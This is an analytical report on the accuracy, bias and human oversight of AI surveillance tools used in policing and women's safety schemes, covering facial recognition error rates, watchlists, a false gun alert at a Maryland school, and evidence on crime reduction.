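It is also unclear when the timing starts. Dainik Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, describes the figure as the average time for police help to arrive, which could be measured from the call, the operator's answer or dispatch. In January 2023, for example, Bengaluru's police allowed up to three minutes to take details, two to assign a patrol car and nine for the drive. Measuring from dispatch would cut their maximum from 14 minutes to nine without any car arriving sooner. There is no evidence that Delhi did this, but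 the published claim doesn't rule it out.

An average can hide long delays. If nine patrols arrive in five minutes and the tenth takes 35, the average is eight minutes. Delhi has given no breakdown by district, time of day or type of call, so the average for women reporting harassment could be better or worse. Police took 19 minutes to reach a 72-year-old woman's house after her daughter, who was testing the Say Help app, set off an alert that looked urgent.

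Response times don't include the time before someone calls. In September 2026, three men sexually assaulted a 17-year-old girl in Delhi's Aastha Kunj Park. She and a friend had entered the park at about 7:30 pm, and the friend called the police at about 8:45 pm, according to The New Indian Express' *A safety net with too many holes* (2026). The newspaper points out that this gap doesn't prove the emergency service failed. But a faster patrol can't make up for the time when a victim is unable to call.

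Claims in Maharashtra show why the definition of response time matters. Shetty's *Pune City Police Rank 29th In Maharashtra's Dial 112 Emergency Response* reports that Sangli, the state's fastest district, averaged 4 minutes 11 seconds in July 2026. Mid-Day's *Fadnavis says Maharashtra Police's Dial 112 response time cut to 3 minutes* (2026) reports that the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, said in November that the response time for the whole state was three minutes. The two figures probably measure different things, because otherwise the state as a whole would have become faster by November than its fastest district was in July.

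### What the apps record and who can see it

Say Help sends video, sound and location to the control room and the user's emergency contacts. The phone shows no visible sign that it is recording. Salgaonkar said that nobody can download the feed, that his own staff lose access once an alert is closed, and that only one authorised person in Delhi Police can search for a particular alert. Police who want the footage must make a formal request under India's criminal procedure code, so the company keeps recordings, but Salgaonkar did not say for how long.

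The app can also keep listening for its trigger phrase after the user closes it, which a less experienced user may not realise. People near the user have no say in whether the app films them. Ntasha Bhardwaj, a criminologist, told Rizwan that there was "no clear consent framework" for bystanders or even for users.

The safety app Himmat stored the contact details of users' relatives on a server. Its successor, Delhi Police's *Himmat Plus*, sends audio and video to the police, but its App Store listing doesn't include details of how they handle personal data.

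Vehicle trackers collect data even if nobody presses the button. Staff at Bengaluru's centre can see each vehicle's owner, speed and live position, and owners have used the trackers to find drivers who disappeared with their vehicles. The tender for the Safe City cameras that Citizen Matters examined sets storage at 30 days for ordinary footage, 60 days for flagged footage and no limit for "critical incidents". An accidental press at a Safety Island could therefore double the time the police keep a recording of whoever was nearby. The police did not tell Citizen Matters which ranks could view what.

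Bengaluru's 112 service masks callers' phone numbers, so a patrol officer can ring a woman back without learning hers. Other services could copy this safeguard.

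## Who is wrongly flagged most often, and why?

In the year to September 2025, London's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were black. If half of all passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about one time in 18. The software may misidentify black faces more often, the police may have put the cameras where more black people walk, or the watchlist may have held more black faces. Ten cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

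A person's yearly burden from false alerts is roughly

burden = *n* × *f* × *H*

A person's expected yearly burden from false alerts is *n* × *f* × *H*, where *n* is the number of times she passes a camera in a year, *f* is the chance that one passage raises a false alert about her, and *H* is the harm each alert does. Camera placement affects *n*, the software and the watchlist affect *f*, and the police response affects *H*, since one officer may ask for her name and another may search her. Someone for whom each factor is three times the average has 27 times the burden of someone who is average on all three.

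### Error rates by race and sex

British police use software from Cognitec to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, commissioned by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The laboratory searched for the faces of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, black and white people. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was wrong.

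| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for an Asian volunteer was about 100 times as likely to return a wrong match as a search for a white one. The combined rate for black people was 5.5%, but the rates for women and men were far apart. Only 60 of the volunteers were black women, so their true rate could be from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

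The person at risk in these searches is a stranger in the database who looks like the person in the picture. She may become a suspect in a crime she had nothing to do with.

A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but it also made the software miss more true matches. Among volunteers who were in the database, it still found 98% of the Asian volunteers, compared with 87% of the black volunteers.

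Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey report that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches were probably false, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory's test lost only about 7% of true matches. But the volunteers' pictures in that test were sharp. Police often search with blurred stills, which score lower even when the match is right, so the change may have lost some real leads too. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold the police use now.

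In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that face searches were still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) had said that a replacement algorithm could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The problem affects more than one supplier. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups persist in the US government's tests of face matching products.

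The British results matter for Lucknow because Cognitec also supplies the face matching there. The laboratory's "Asian" group includes people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, so these results are the closest available evidence on how the software handles Indian faces. The evidence is indirect because the software version and threshold used in Lucknow are unknown. If the results do apply there, nearly everyone in the city would face a high false positive rate, rather than only a minority. The British category is also too broad to show whether the software does worse on people from some parts of India than others.

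### A live system with too few errors to compare

The latest British test of live face matching is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used recordings from 2022, when the same group of volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. The laboratory ran the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, then scaled the results down to a more realistic list of 18,000.

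At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, the software would raise about one false alert per 5,700 passages. (Corsight's thresholds aren't comparable with Cognitec's because the two use different scales.) The laboratory found no significant difference between groups and called the system equitable at this setting, but only three volunteers had triggered any false alerts, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

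At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers triggered false alerts, and none were white. With an 18,000-face list, the expected false alert rate was one in 1,900 overall but about one in 375 for black women. The College of Policing's guidance suggests staying below one in 1,000 in most situations, so a force could stay within that limit on average while far exceeding it for black women.

Essex Police commissioned a second study from Cambridge University, which found a different imbalance. Computer Weekly reported that the software was significantly better at correctly identifying black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups. The force suspended its cameras, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

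Correct matches can also lead police to stop people who are doing nothing wrong, as happened at the Notting Hill Carnival. If the software recognises black people more reliably than other people, they will make up a disproportionate share of those stopped this way.

Essex Police (2026) later wrote that neither study had found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. That fairly describes the laboratory's results at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 and below.

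### Where the cameras stand

Even software that treats every face identically can burden people unequally. Suppose it has a false positive rate of 0.01% per passage for everyone. The chance of at least one false alert in *n* passages is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

A street vendor who passes 20 cameras a day makes 7,300 passes a year and has about a 52% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in that time. An office worker who drives to work and passes two cameras a day makes 730 passes a year and has about a 7% chance.

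This assumes that every passage carries an independent chance of error, but in practice the same faces trigger false alerts repeatedly. The rates in the Corsight test imply that one black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, on about half of her ten walks.

The opposite extreme is that one person in 10,000 looks so much like someone on the list that every camera flags her, and nobody else ever triggers a false alert. The rate per passage is still 0.01%, but she gets 7,300 false alerts a year if she passes 20 cameras a day, or 730 if she passes two. Real systems fall between the two extremes. At either extreme, people who pass ten times as many cameras get ten times as many false alerts on average.

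The best-known Indian study of placement is *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*, a 2021 working paper from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent think tank. Vidhi mapped the areas that Delhi's police stations cover and concluded that police use of face recognition would be more likely to target Muslims. Quartz reported that Muslim-dominated areas had more police stations than others. The Caravan quotes the paper as basing its conclusion on both the map and "historical systemic biases in policing Muslim communities."

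The map can show that police stations are unevenly spread and that Muslims are over-represented in the areas with the most policing, but not that Muslims trigger more false alerts. That conclusion assumes the police will use face matching most where they already have the most stations, which is plausible but untested. Delhi's new cameras could instead be placed according to crime reports, traffic or the police's list of dark spots. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the paper as an analysis of existing cameras, which would be more direct evidence, but Vidhi's own summary mentions only police station areas.

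For Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad*, volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in parts of two Hyderabad neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh. Assuming that each camera could see at least 30 metres, they estimated that cameras covered 53.7% of the surveyed area in Kala Pathar and 62.7% in Kishan Bagh. The second figure looks like a mistake, because the areas Amnesty gives work out at 67.2%. Either way, a resident would find it hard to cross these neighbourhoods without being in view of a camera. The two figures alone don't show inequality, because that would require the same count in a richer part of the city.

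In Bengaluru the unequal placement was deliberate, since the tender called for Safety Islands in poor neighbourhoods. The police may have had a good reason, if women there are in more danger or less likely to have a phone. Residents would still pass more cameras, and so face more chances of a false alert from any software the police connect to those cameras.

### Who is on the list

A false match happens when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, so a watchlist also affects people who aren't on it. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnic group.

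In a hypothetical city with two groups of equal size, a watchlist contains 7,500 people from group A and 2,500 from group B. The software never confuses people from different groups, and the chance of it confusing any two people within a group is one in 100 million. Each time a camera scans an innocent person, the chance of a false match is therefore 0.0075% for someone from group A and 0.0025% for someone from group B. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but innocent people in group A face three times the risk because their group has three times as many people on the watchlist.

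Lists drawn from police records reflect whom the police have arrested. In England and Wales, black people made up 4% of the population in the 2021 census but nearly 10% of the arrests in the figures the National Physical Laboratory used. The laboratory estimated how much this disparity affects searches of the custody database. Using a threshold of 0.70, it calculated which groups the wrong matches would come from, first with equal numbers of searches for each group and then with searches in proportion to arrests.

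| Group | Wrong top matches, equal searches | Share of arrests | Wrong top matches, searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

When each group is searched for equally often, black women make up the largest share of wrong matches and white men the smallest. When searches are proportional to each group's arrests, white men make up the largest share. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. The last two columns still show the algorithm's bias, since black women account for 1% of searches but 9% of wrong matches.

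These are estimates for a database with equal numbers from every group. A real custody database is mostly male, so it contains fewer women whom the software could wrongly match to a suspect.

Old records can also keep people on a list after they should have been removed. Bot Mutiny summarises inspectors' findings that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. The groups that police arrest most will tend to appear most often in these images.

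Delhi's watchlist at Jantar Mantar included people with a police record, and Lucknow's scenarios include people on bail, so both depend on earlier police decisions. In a Wire story carried by the Pulitzer Center, Srinivas Kodali, a technology activist in Hyderabad, said that the police hold deep social, religious and caste biases, and that tools such as face recognition magnify them. Comparing the lists' breakdown by religion and caste with each city's population and with convictions would show whether he is right about these two cities.

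### What police do after an alert

The consequences of a false alert vary widely. Most of London's false matches delayed people by no more than a few minutes, but Shaun Thompson says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

Such cases show that responses vary, but not whether race, religion or sex affects them. To find out, researchers would have to compare what officers do after similar alerts about people from different groups. The closest British evidence is about the earlier decision of whose face to scan.

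South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the picture with custody photographs. In 2025, they chose to scan 271 people, including 14 children. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, against about 7% of the area's population and 11% of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. If the scans had matched the pattern of arrests, about 30 people from ethnic minorities would have been scanned. The actual number was about 65, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

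Prejudice is one possible explanation. Another is that officers made most scans in Cardiff or Swansea, where the population may be more diverse than in the area as a whole. The force said that the figures raised concerns and that it was reviewing its approach. Whatever the reason, each additional scan adds to the chance of a false match.

Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* reports that Delhi police arrested several people on the basis of face recognition alone. One of them, whom the story calls Ali, lived in a poor part of north-east Delhi. He was arrested in March 2020 and spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. His case shows how large *H* can be, but not whether a richer man with the same match would have avoided jail.

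### Lucknow's women, trans people and sex workers

When Lucknow's police announced their cameras in 2021, critics predicted that the project would harm some of the women it was meant to protect. Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation warned in Dawn's *Privacy fears in India as police ready facial recognition* (2021) that police could harass women who triggered alerts. Ambika Tandon of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bengaluru, told The Washington Informer that such systems assume a "good victim", a woman doing things in public that the police approve of. She expected sex workers, daily wage workers, homeless women and beggars to be uncomfortable under the cameras.

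Their worry also has a technical basis. Someone who begs or sells sex may stand in one place for hours, often at night, which is the behavior a loitering rule detects. In the French trials, the software misclassified homeless people who were sitting still as abandoned objects.

In 2025 The Wire interviewed more than 15 women and trans people across Lucknow, according to the Pulitzer Center story. Most reported frequent harassment in public, including stalking and groping, often in places the cameras covered. None had received help because of the AI cameras, and only one said she felt safer near them. Most distrusted the police more than the technology. Trans people and sex workers said surveillance had made existing police prejudice worse and their work more precarious.

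A 22-year-old trans woman who begs for a living said that police had recently beaten her at the Charbagh bus stand. By her account, she was standing quietly when an officer asked why she was there and began hitting her with a stick before she could answer. Others joined in. "They must have received a wrong tip," she said. Nothing in her account connects the beating to a camera alert, and a tip could be a phone call or an informer's remark.

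She believed that cameras had recorded it, so the video could have been evidence in her favour. But she made no complaint because she feared retaliation from the police, who also control the recordings.

The interviews show why the same alert may affect people differently. A woman who expects officers to help her may not mind an unneeded visit from a patrol, but the same visit could frighten someone whom police have beaten. The interviews can't show how often police mistreat trans people, or whether the cameras changed that, because the reporters spoke to a small group they chose themselves.

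### Was the gun detector in Maryland biased?

In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County flagged Taki Allen, a black pupil who was holding a bag of crisps, and armed police confronted him. The state's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the software "did not show any bias", The Banner reported. The office had also received complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged pupils and pupils of colour.

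The Inspector General reasoned that the software analyzes only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. According to the report, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The company instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He doubts the software works properly on black people, especially those with dark skin. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

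The Inspector General's argument doesn't settle whether the software is racially biased. Face matching software also works without being told anyone's race, yet Cognitec's made about 100 times as many errors for Asian volunteers as for white ones. A gun detector could make more errors for one race than another if, for example, its training pictures showed few dark hands holding harmless objects, or if it relied on the contrast between the hand and the object. Neither possibility is evidence that Omnilert's detector is biased. The explanation about the hand may be correct for this alert, but one alert isn't enough to tell whether the software makes the same mistake more often with black pupils.

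The school district probably has much of the data to find out, because the software has sent thousands of alerts since 2023. Reviewers could record the apparent race of the person in each false alert and compare the totals, school by school, with the racial makeup of the pupils who pass the same cameras. Otherwise, schools with more cameras would distort the result. If a school had equal numbers of black and white pupils and 200 false alerts, a split of 110 to 90 could easily be chance, but 140 to 60 would be hard to explain that way.

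A staged test would better isolate the effect of skin tone. Volunteers with different skin tones could hold the same crisp packets, phones and water bottles in the same positions, under the same lights, in front of the school's cameras.

Neither study would answer Davis's question about the principal, and the finding about the software doesn't either. Staff passed fewer than 1% of the alerts to the police, probably 100 cases at most, and the pictures in those cases likely differed in many ways besides race. Researchers could instead show principals and security staff the same ambiguous images, edited so that only the pupil's skin colour changes, and ask whether they would call the police.

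## Do human reviewers stop false alerts before they do harm?

Human reviewers reject most false alerts, but a rejection helps only if it reaches everyone who might act on the alert. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, three officials correctly cancelled a gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

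Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

- 7:04 pm: Omnilert, the gun-detection system, issued an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 pm: Two school safety managers and a facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
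- 7:17 pm: The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23 pm: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The students have since sued. They say eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, 2026). According to their complaint, police were there by 7:21, two minutes earlier than in the official timeline (Raw Story, *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos*, 2026).

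Omnilert's monitoring staff had already checked the alert before it reached the school. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that they review any detection above a set score. The lawsuit says the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and that these reviewers passed the alert on. The company's reviewers therefore missed the error. The three officials caught it, but the principal revived the alert 11 minutes later.

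The principal had no formal part in the decision. Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and other staff are notified only "for awareness purposes". The principal received a text message with a link to the video, watched it and paused it to enlarge the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The Banner reported that the principal told investigators they noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

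Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Inspector General recommended reviewing that number. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of mistakenly acting on any given cancelled alert. Over 2,000 cancelled alerts, 15 recipients would make about three such mistakes and five recipients would make about one. But a shorter list may leave out the person closest to a real gun.

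The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the Inspector General could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and received no individual training. The report recommended training twice a year and moving everyone from text messages to the Omnilert app so that they all see alerts in the same format.

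The alert also sounded more certain each time someone passed it on. The principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. By the time officers set out, a detection that three people had rejected had become a report of someone with a weapon. Ten people in the police department had received the original notification, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, according to the lawsuit.

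Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". The evidence fits his view better than it fits blaming the principal alone, because a call to the safety office, a cancellation visible on the enlarged picture or a status check at the precinct could each have prevented the armed response.

### How well people spot a wrong face match

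The reviewers at Kenwood judged the picture correctly, but reviewers don't always do so. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people with no training in comparing faces accept the mistakes of face matching software. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the study.

The researchers used four commercial algorithms and sharp, passport-style photographs. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. They then took the three highest-scoring wrong matches between each threshold and the next, nine per algorithm, and added three pairs that showed the same person.

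Each of the 801 reviewers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

| How often the software makes a match this close by mistake | Wrong matches that reviewers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
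| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The last column measures how well reviewers could tell true matches from wrong ones:

*d′* = *z*(share of true matches accepted) − *z*(share of wrong matches accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0. Reviewers accepted 67% of the true matches, and putting that into the formula gives the 10% in the middle row.

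The paper's discussion says that detection of wrong matches "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but its results show a much smaller fall, from 91.5% to 79%. The share of wrong matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled.

A strict threshold leaves reviewers far fewer mistakes to catch, but the remaining ones are harder to spot because they involve people who look very much alike. The next table applies the reviewers' results to a million comparisons between different people. The study did not test the very closest matches, so the 21% acceptance rate used for them is an assumption.

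| Threshold set to allow | Wrong matches by the software | Wrong matches left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 2 |

The strictest of these settings would let through ten wrong matches without a reviewer, compared with 88 at the loosest setting with one. A police force that lowers its threshold because "a human checks every match" is therefore likely to end up with more errors.

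The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. The algorithms missed at most about 1% of true matches at any of these settings, so on good photographs a stricter threshold would lose far fewer real matches than an untrained reviewer does. Both figures would be worse with blurred street images. The study probably exaggerates the reviewers' losses, though, because it used the lowest-scoring true matches it had, and because nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers too ready to answer "different".

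Some algorithms make mistakes that are harder for reviewers to spot. The published scores imply that, on the closest matches, reviewers accepted about 29% of one algorithm's errors but only about 17% of another's, even though the two algorithms had similar error rates. A police force that buys software based on accuracy alone could miss this difference.

Police street cameras may produce harder cases than any in the study. London's Metropolitan Police recorded one false alert per 313,000 faces, with at least 15,000 people on each watchlist. That is about one wrong match in five billion comparisons, so the few people wrongly flagged may look very much like someone on the list. An officer who compares only the two pictures could easily accept the false match. Talking to the person and checking their name is a much better test, but police have to stop the person to do it.

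Human reviewers can reject more than 90% of false alerts and still pass on mostly false ones to the police. In the invented city, cameras raise 18 true alerts and 5,000 false ones a day. If operators judged street scenes as well as the reviewers judged the easiest face pairs, they would reject 4,575 of the false alerts and six of the true ones. The police would receive 12 true alerts and 425 false ones, a precision of about 3%.

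### Automation bias

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell reviewers the software's result. Control room operators usually know it, because they are responding to the software's alert. They may do worse than the reviewers in the study because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence points against it.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw an earlier decision about whether each pair showed the same person, and others saw only the faces. Seeing an earlier decision shifted people's own judgements towards it.

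The effect was similar whether volunteers were told that a computer or a person had made the decision, although they trusted people less than computers at this task. So deference to machines can't fully explain it. Any earlier verdict, including a colleague's, may influence the next reviewer.

This matters when a system has several layers of review. If Omnilert's staff wrongly pass 10% of false alerts and a school's staff would also wrongly pass 10%, independent checks would let through 1%. If the school's staff assume that the company has already checked properly, and so pass half of what they receive, 5% get through. (These rates are invented too.)

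Automation bias is not inevitable. The three officials at Kenwood rejected an alert that had a high score and had already passed a human check. It is also unclear whether the principal trusted the software too much. The principal may have looked at the enlarged picture and thought it showed a gun, without knowing that anyone had disagreed.

Explanations from the software may help reviewers, but may make matters worse if they give reviewers more confidence in a wrong finding. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026), nine public safety professionals tried a tool that uses a language model to describe events in video from patrol robots. They reported less manual work and more confidence when the model explained its findings, but they also worried about false alarms. These findings come from interviews, so they show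 how users felt about the tool but not whether it improved their decisions.

As a simple precaution, operators can judge the picture before they see the software's score or a colleague's verdict. This takes slightly longer, and they still know that something triggered an alert, but it would keep them from relying on a displayed "90%" to decide a doubtful case.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue pushes reviewers the other way. People who receive many false alerts start to ignore them, answer late or check them carelessly.

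In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a separate task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them.

Answering only some alarms is a poor strategy if reviewers can't tell which ones are real. If 25 out of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers 25 at random will catch about six of the true ones, miss about 19 and waste about 19 responses on false ones. It would be better to answer either all 100 or none, depending on how much more harm a missed case does than a needless response.

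The experiment is old, and students in a laboratory have less at stake than police operators, who can also check an image. Its main finding still fits some deployments. Supervisors at Willesden Green station left nearly 40% of live alerts unacknowledged, although some supervisors may have been busy.

Fatigue and automation bias can affect the same control room. An operator who has stopped expecting real threats may glance at an alert about a woman being followed and dismiss it, then accept a face match because it has a high percentage score. Telling staff to be more sceptical would help with the face match but could make them more likely to dismiss the alert about the woman.

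The most direct way to reduce operators' fatigue is to reduce false alerts. A force can also test its operators by mixing staged alerts, some true and some false, with real ones and counting how many the operators judge correctly. The force needs a safeguard to prevent anyone from sending a patrol to a staged threat, and the test adds to the operators' workload.

### Who gets the blame, and what the check makes acceptable

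When an automated system fails, people often blame its human operator. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, designers and managers had shaped what the operators could see and do, but the operators received much of the public criticism. Elish argues that operators can be blamed beyond the control they had, even if they made mistakes.

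Kenwood partly fits this pattern. School officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and the district said police responded because the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. That is true, but it leaves out why a cancelled alert could still look active on a phone. But the principal had more control than many control room operators do, and could have waited for an answer from the safety office. The lawsuit also names the company, the county and the school board, so the principal is not the only one being blamed.

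In Lucknow, an operator may have to judge an alert every minute or two. If an operator approves a false alert and police hurt someone, disciplining that operator would not change the screen or workload for the next one.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that is too unreliable to use without one.

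Few city councils would let a detector with a precision of 0.4% send out patrol cars by itself. A proposal to buy one sounds much safer if it adds that "an operator will verify every alert", even if nobody has tested whether operators can do this 5,000 times a day. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case.

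The face matching study only partly supports Green. Untrained people caught 79% to 91.5% of the software's errors, so it would be wrong to say that they can't oversee it. But reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. Nobody could have known either result without running the test, which is a good reason to require such a test before buying the software.

### When review works

Baltimore County's records suggest that human review can remove a very large number of errors. Matthews reports that the Inspector General found Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. At that rate, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than 1% of those, or at most three or four, would need a call to the police.

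Human reviewers may not account for the full 96%, since the software also drops detections below a set score. The figure also means that the software makes more mistakes than schools see. If staff received nearly 10,000 alerts in two years, the software flagged about 250,000 objects, or roughly one per camera per month. There is also no published count of real guns among the rejected detections, which matters because a reviewer could remove every false alert by rejecting everything.

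Some false alerts also get past the reviewers. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that staff at the school, in the same county, relocated students after an alert about a possible gun, and that police found no threat. Under the district's procedure, police respond only after safety staff validate an alert, so either the staff validated this one or somebody bypassed them, as at Kenwood. If the picture was unclear, sending police to look may have been reasonable, as long as they didn't treat the students as armed.

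Careful review takes a lot of staff time. At Kenwood, three people spent up to two minutes on one alert. Giving every alert in Lucknow the same attention would take 63 to 75 operators working eight hours a day, far more than the control room had. A city that can't pay for that many people has to reduce the number of alerts or check them less carefully.

Reviewers also need enough information to recognise a mistake. A short video is usually better than a still, because it may show a pupil eating from the object that was flagged as a gun. Responding officers need to know where the report came from. After searching the students at Kenwood, one officer told them that "AI is not the best", according to the complaint. Police who already doubted the system might have approached differently if the dispatcher had told them that software had raised the alert and three people had rejected it.

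Above all, a reviewer's cancellation has to stop the response. At Kenwood, the cancellation closed the alert inside Omnilert but did not prevent the precinct from sending officers. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, a web page by the civil rights group representing the students, proposes that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also proposes that the designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

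The status check would take seconds and would probably have prevented the armed response. The rule on overrides is riskier, because a principal who can see a gun that the reviewers missed shouldn't have to wait for their agreement before calling the police. A better rule would let anyone report what they have seen themselves, but require a dispatcher to contact the reviewers when the only evidence is a picture from a cancelled alert.

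The district has retrained administrators and police and said it will adopt the Inspector General's recommendations, but people forget training and staff change. If the software stamped "cancelled" across the picture and any enlarged copy, it would warn even people who had not been trained, though it could not mark a screenshot taken before the cancellation.

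## Do the systems reduce harassment and violence?

Cameras reduce some property crime, but controlled studies have not shown that they reduce violence. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether software that detects threatening behaviour prevents harassment. This evidence matters because false alerts cause harm, which a system can justify only by preventing other harm.

Supporters of the cameras expect three benefits. Men may hold back if they think the police are watching, an alert may bring a patrol sooner, and a recording may help detectives find and convict an attacker.

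### Delhi's recorded crime

In November 2026 Delhi Police told the home ministry that sexual crimes had fallen sharply since 2016. IANS's *25 pc drop in sexual crimes against women, children in Delhi* (2026) gives the number of registered cases:

| Offence | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual offences against children | 2,155 | 1,608 | −25% |
| Molestation | 918 | 337 | −63% |
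| Outraging a woman's modesty | 4,165 | 1,708 | −59% |

Singh reports that even officials attribute the fall to a combination of more CCTV, faster emergency response, more women officers, community work and more prosecutions. Delhi also has 125 "Pink Booths" where women can seek help, 35 all-women patrol vans and self-defence courses that have reached 570,000 people. Citywide totals can't show which of these measures worked.

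The Safe City cameras could have caused very little of the fall, because most were still idle in 2025. Delhi's older cameras may have contributed more.

Registered cases are also a poor measure of harassment. India's National Commission for Women surveyed 12,770 women in 31 cities for a report called NARI 2025, according to DW. Seven per cent said they had experienced harassment in public in 2024, and only one in three victims reported it, according to Herald Goa's *40% women feel unsafe in public*. Republic World's *'NARI 2025' Reveals Alarming Statistics About Women's Safety* puts the share who went to the authorities at 22%, and contrasts the 7% with 0.07% in official crime statistics for 2022.

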